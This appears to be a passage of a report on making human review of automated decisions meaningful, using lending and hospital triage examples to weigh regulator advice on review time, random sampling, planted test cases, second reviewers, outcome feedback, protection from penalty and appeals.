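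The EDPS also recommends displaying the system's confidence in each output. This helps reviewers decide which outputs to examine, but it won't alert them to errors the system makes with high confidence.

### Enough time

Suppose a lender receives 600 applications a day and has four reviewers who each work seven hours, or 1,680 minutes in total. If reviewers must sign every decision, they have 2.8 minutes for each. If they must sign only the 90 decisions in which the system is least certain, they have 18.7 minutes for each, and the other 510 applicants receive a decision that no one has reviewed.

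Suppose also that the system makes 50 errors a day, 20 of them in the 90 uncertain cases and 30 in the rest.

| What reviewers see | Cases per day | Minutes per case | Errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 2.8 | 50 |
| The 90 least certain cases | 90 | 18.7 | 20 |
| Those 90 and a random tenth of the rest | 141 | 11.9 | 23 on average |

Reviewers who see only the uncertain cases will miss the 30 errors that the system makes with confidence, which could include refusals of parents on leave. But they will have enough time to read a file and telephone someone.

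This exchange increases the total number of errors caught only if reviewers are more than two and a half times as likely to spot an error in 18.7 minutes as in 2.8. If rushed reviewers would catch a fifth of all errors, or 10 of the 50, slower reviewers have to catch more than half of the 20 they cover.

Random checks of unreferred cases would catch some of the system's confident errors. The EDPS gives a tenth as an example rate for sampling decision logs. At that rate, about 3 of the 30 confident errors would reach a reviewer each day, and the other 27 would go unchecked. The larger benefit is finding patterns. After 20 working days, reviewers would have checked 1,020 unreferred cases and found about 60 errors, if they recognised every one. From this the lender could estimate that the system gets between about 4.6% and 7.5% of unreferred cases wrong. If 25 of the 60 errors involved parental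 leave, the lender could correct the model or send all such applicants to a person. Most errors with no common cause would still go undetected.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, so the lender should check its sample before it sends the decision letters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing random cases in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers can't blindly trust its selection. This probably works best if nothing on the screen shows which cases are random.

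The slower design has a legal drawback in Britain. Under the ICO's draft, the 459 decisions a day that nobody checks would still be solely automated, so the safeguards for automated decisions would apply to them. Going back to 600 signatures at 2.8 minutes each might appear to avoid those duties, but the regulator could still find that such quick reviews weren't meaningful.

The Dutch regulator says there is no ideal review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It recommends going through several cases with reviewers to see how long they take. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. Kaiser's remote nurses have nearly this arrangement. Even if the staff manual allows generous time for each review, a manager's daily target can keep reviewers from using it.

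A triage nurse sees nearly every patient anyway, so a hospital can't save her time by referring fewer cases. It would have to add staff at busy hours or take other tasks away from her.

### A judgement before the advice

People tend to hold on to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "cognitive forcing" and suggests using it for some cases, then comparing the reviewer's decisions with the algorithm's.

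There is good evidence that reviewers anchor on advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the advice is weaker. The EDPS says that delayed disclosure can reduce automation bias, and gives radiology as an example, but it reports no figures. In one microloan experiment, evaluators who decided first made better final decisions than either they or the algorithm made alone. But every evaluator decided first, so the experiment can't show how much the order contributed. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the advice before or after making their own decision, and would make some of the advice wrong.

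Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the system's recommendation makes high rates of agreement easier to interpret, even if it doesn't improve decisions. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have been deferring to the system or reaching the same conclusions independently.

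Having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer adds little work when they have to study the file anyway. This suits lending better than deterioration alerts, which a hospital can't hold back while a nurse forms an opinion. Triage falls in between, and software can be designed to wait until the nurse has assigned a level, as KATE does. Reviewers who have committed to an answer might also defend it against good advice.

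Reviewers can defeat the safeguard by entering a placeholder as their first judgement. A nurse might enter level 3 for every patient without assessing them, then change it to match the software's recommendation. First answers that hardly vary, or that reviewers nearly always change to match the advice, would reveal this.

The Dutch regulator also suggests other ways to make reviewers think, such as adding control questions, regularly giving them cases without any algorithmic output, and varying how the output looks, for example by sometimes naming the particular risk instead of giving a score. It acknowledges that a different presentation could itself change a decision, so two similar applicants might get different results.

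### Reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

Many organisations ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the system, which makes agreement the easier choice. If a written reason takes three minutes and a reviewer has 2.8 minutes per case, she falls behind every time she disagrees. Asking for reasons either way removes this difference in writing time. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says training should enable reviewers to justify accepting an outcome as well as rejecting it.

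The evidence is indirect. Students in the simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy, but the experiment did not compare requiring reasons for every decision with requiring them only for overrides.

A one-minute note on each of 600 cases would take 10 of the reviewers' 28 hours, but notes on 90 cases would take an hour and a half. Under pressure, reviewers will paste "consistent with policy" into every file or have a language model write something plausible. To check for this, an auditor could separate ten notes from their files and ask an experienced colleague to match them. A note that would fit any of the ten files is poor evidence that the reviewer read the file it came from.

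### A second reviewer for overrides

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions and describes two ways to apply it. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing what the other decided. Parallel review costs about twice as much, but it protects each reviewer from being anchored by the other's decision.

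A second reviewer can catch an override that rests on a prejudice or a misread document. The evidence that a second reviewer also catches the software's errors is mixed at best, because earlier research found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. If only overrides go to a second reviewer, disagreeing with the software again becomes more trouble than agreeing with it. The lender can reduce this problem by sending an equal number of agreements to the second reviewer, without marking which are which.

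In triage, waiting for a colleague could harm the patient. A hospital could let a nurse raise a patient's urgency above the suggested level on her own, and require a second opinion only when she wants to lower it. That would protect patients from being rated less urgent than they are, which is the more dangerous mistake, though it would probably put more patients in the urgent levels.

The EDPS wants organisations to record how often reviewers agree with one another and to have a documented way to settle disagreements. A second reviewer who always agrees may be signing off without checking the decision.

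### Planted test cases

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly planting misleading data or wrong outputs, which it calls "mystery shopping". The EDPS describes a similar method used in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS credits it with keeping screeners alert but gives no figures on how much it helps.

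Planted cases help measure how many errors reviewers catch, even if they don't make anyone more attentive. Suppose the lender plants three a day among its reviewers' files. If the team catches 36 of the 60 planted over 20 working days, its true catch rate is probably between 47% and 71%. A month of tests can therefore show that the team misses a lot of errors, but each reviewer sees only about 15 planted cases, which is too few to rank individuals fairly.

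The lender must also ensure that a planted case never affects a real applicant. The planted errors should copy mistakes the system has made before, because easy errors make the test worthless. Announcing the test day in advance would also make it worthless.

These safeguards can fit into the same working day. The reviewers handle 144 files, made up of 90 uncertain cases, 51 random ones and three planted ones. If they also spend ten minutes on a second review of each of 15 overrides and 15 agreements, 1,380 minutes remain for first reviews, or 9.6 minutes per file. That is more than three times as long as each file would get if every application needed a signature.

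### Feedback on outcomes

The mathematical model of the doctor and the biopsy machine suggests that reviewers need to see outcomes, but it doesn't show how much feedback would help real underwriters or nurses. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests telling reviewers how accurately they handle algorithmic outputs.

To give reviewers feedback, a lender has to link each decision to later repayments, so the results arrive months or years afterwards. A credit bureau may sometimes be able to show how refused applicants repaid another lender. A hospital can usually give feedback faster. It could send each nurse a few of her past cases every week, with what the doctors eventually found.

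If managers discuss only the overrides that ended badly, reviewers will learn that overriding is dangerous. A random selection of cases would also include overrides that helped and cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system and both were wrong.

### Protection from penalty

Polish job centres also show how easily an employer can discourage disagreement. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advisers received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers rarely went against the algorithm.

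Rewards for speed can have the same effect as threats. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy.

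The Dutch regulator thinks reviewers should be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but it doesn't want wrong decisions to be free of consequences. In practice, managers would have to judge a reviewer by whether she examined the case properly, not by how it turned out. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of a failure, including the software and the workload, before blaming the person who signed. The drawback is that a careless reviewer may keep her job longer while managers establish that she is careless.

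A written assurance like the one at UMass is a good start, but an employer can give one and still pay bonuses for speed. A better test is to compare what happened to staff who wrongly overrode the system with what happened to those who wrongly agreed with it. If only the staff who overrode it had to explain themselves, they aren't protected.

### How much control over overrides?

Safeguards that protect reviewers also protect any prejudice they bring to their decisions. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 60% of the professionals said beforehand that they preferred German applicants, and participants in each country tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Reviewers overrode the fair AI in ways that fitted these preferences, so an organisation could remove bias from its software and its staff could still reintroduce some. But all the participants could override freely,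 so the experiment can't show whether tighter control would have helped.

Too much control over overrides can do more harm than the bad overrides it prevents. Suppose reviewers override 60 recommendations in a month, correcting 40 errors and introducing 20, for a net gain of 20. A second reviewer then upholds 36 of the good overrides and 8 of the bad ones, which raises the net gain to 28. But if staff find the process so unpleasant that they override half as often, the second reviewer upholds only 18 good overrides and 4 bad ones. The net gain falls to 14, less than with no second reviewer, even though a larger share of the remaining overrides are correct.

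The most promising compromise is to control the reasons for overrides rather than their number. A lender could require a reason specific to the applicant and rule out irrelevant ones, such as nationality or a bad experience with another firm in the same industry. It should still let reviewers raise facts that are not on a preset list, as the Dutch regulator recommends. It could also compare overrides across groups of applicants.

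The same logs can deter honest disagreement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may have a "chilling effect" and says much depends on how managers conduct and explain it. Using individual results for training and team results for performance targets might help, though this is a guess. A high override rate should lead managers to inspect the software before they question the staff. The EDPS goes further, saying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

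### A route to contest the decision

Applicants often know what their data leave out, so they can find errors that a reviewer would miss. A right to contest decisions is especially important for the 459 applicants a day in the example whose cases nobody checks.

The ICO says in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, that an organisation must explain how it reached the particular decision. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. That helps her decide what evidence to add when she asks for a review. The organisation has a month to act on her request, and up to two more if the case is complex.

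It matters who reviews an appeal, since Nick van Terheyden won his only when it reached someone outside Cigna. Appeals also miss most errors if few people file them. Suppose 15 of the 27 confident errors that remain each day are wrongful refusals. If 5% of those applicants appeal, the share Cigna expected, the lender will hear from fewer than one of them a day. Almost nobody it wrongly approved will appeal.

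The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions on appeal, because frequent changes may mean the system performs badly. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent, or that the appeal reviewer is looking at the same score and signing off again. Planting a few appeals with decisive new evidence would help distinguish between the two.

A patient who thinks his triage level is wrong needs a nurse to reassess him within minutes, and a sign at the desk should tell him how to ask. The hospital should record each request and how long the patient waited for reassessment.

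### Evidence for an auditor

The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. Many of its items concern whether a procedure exists. The table lists evidence that the safeguard has an effect.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can change a result while the auditor watches, and the change survives to the final decision |
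| Information beyond the score | Some changed results depend on facts that the system didn't have |
| Enough time | Reviewers spend longer on files that conflict with the recommendation, and have no competing target |
| First judgement | First answers vary with the case and don't always change to match the advice |
| Written reasons | A colleague can match the notes to the right files, for agreements as well as overrides |
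| Second reviewer | Second reviewers sometimes disagree, and they see agreements as well as overrides |
| Planted cases | The team catches most realistic errors without rejecting many correct recommendations |
| Feedback | Reviewers receive outcomes for a random selection of cases, and later catch more errors |
| Protection from penalty | Staff who wrongly overrode the system fared no worse than staff who wrongly agreed with it |
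| Route to contest | People know how to appeal, and good new evidence changes the result in time to matter |
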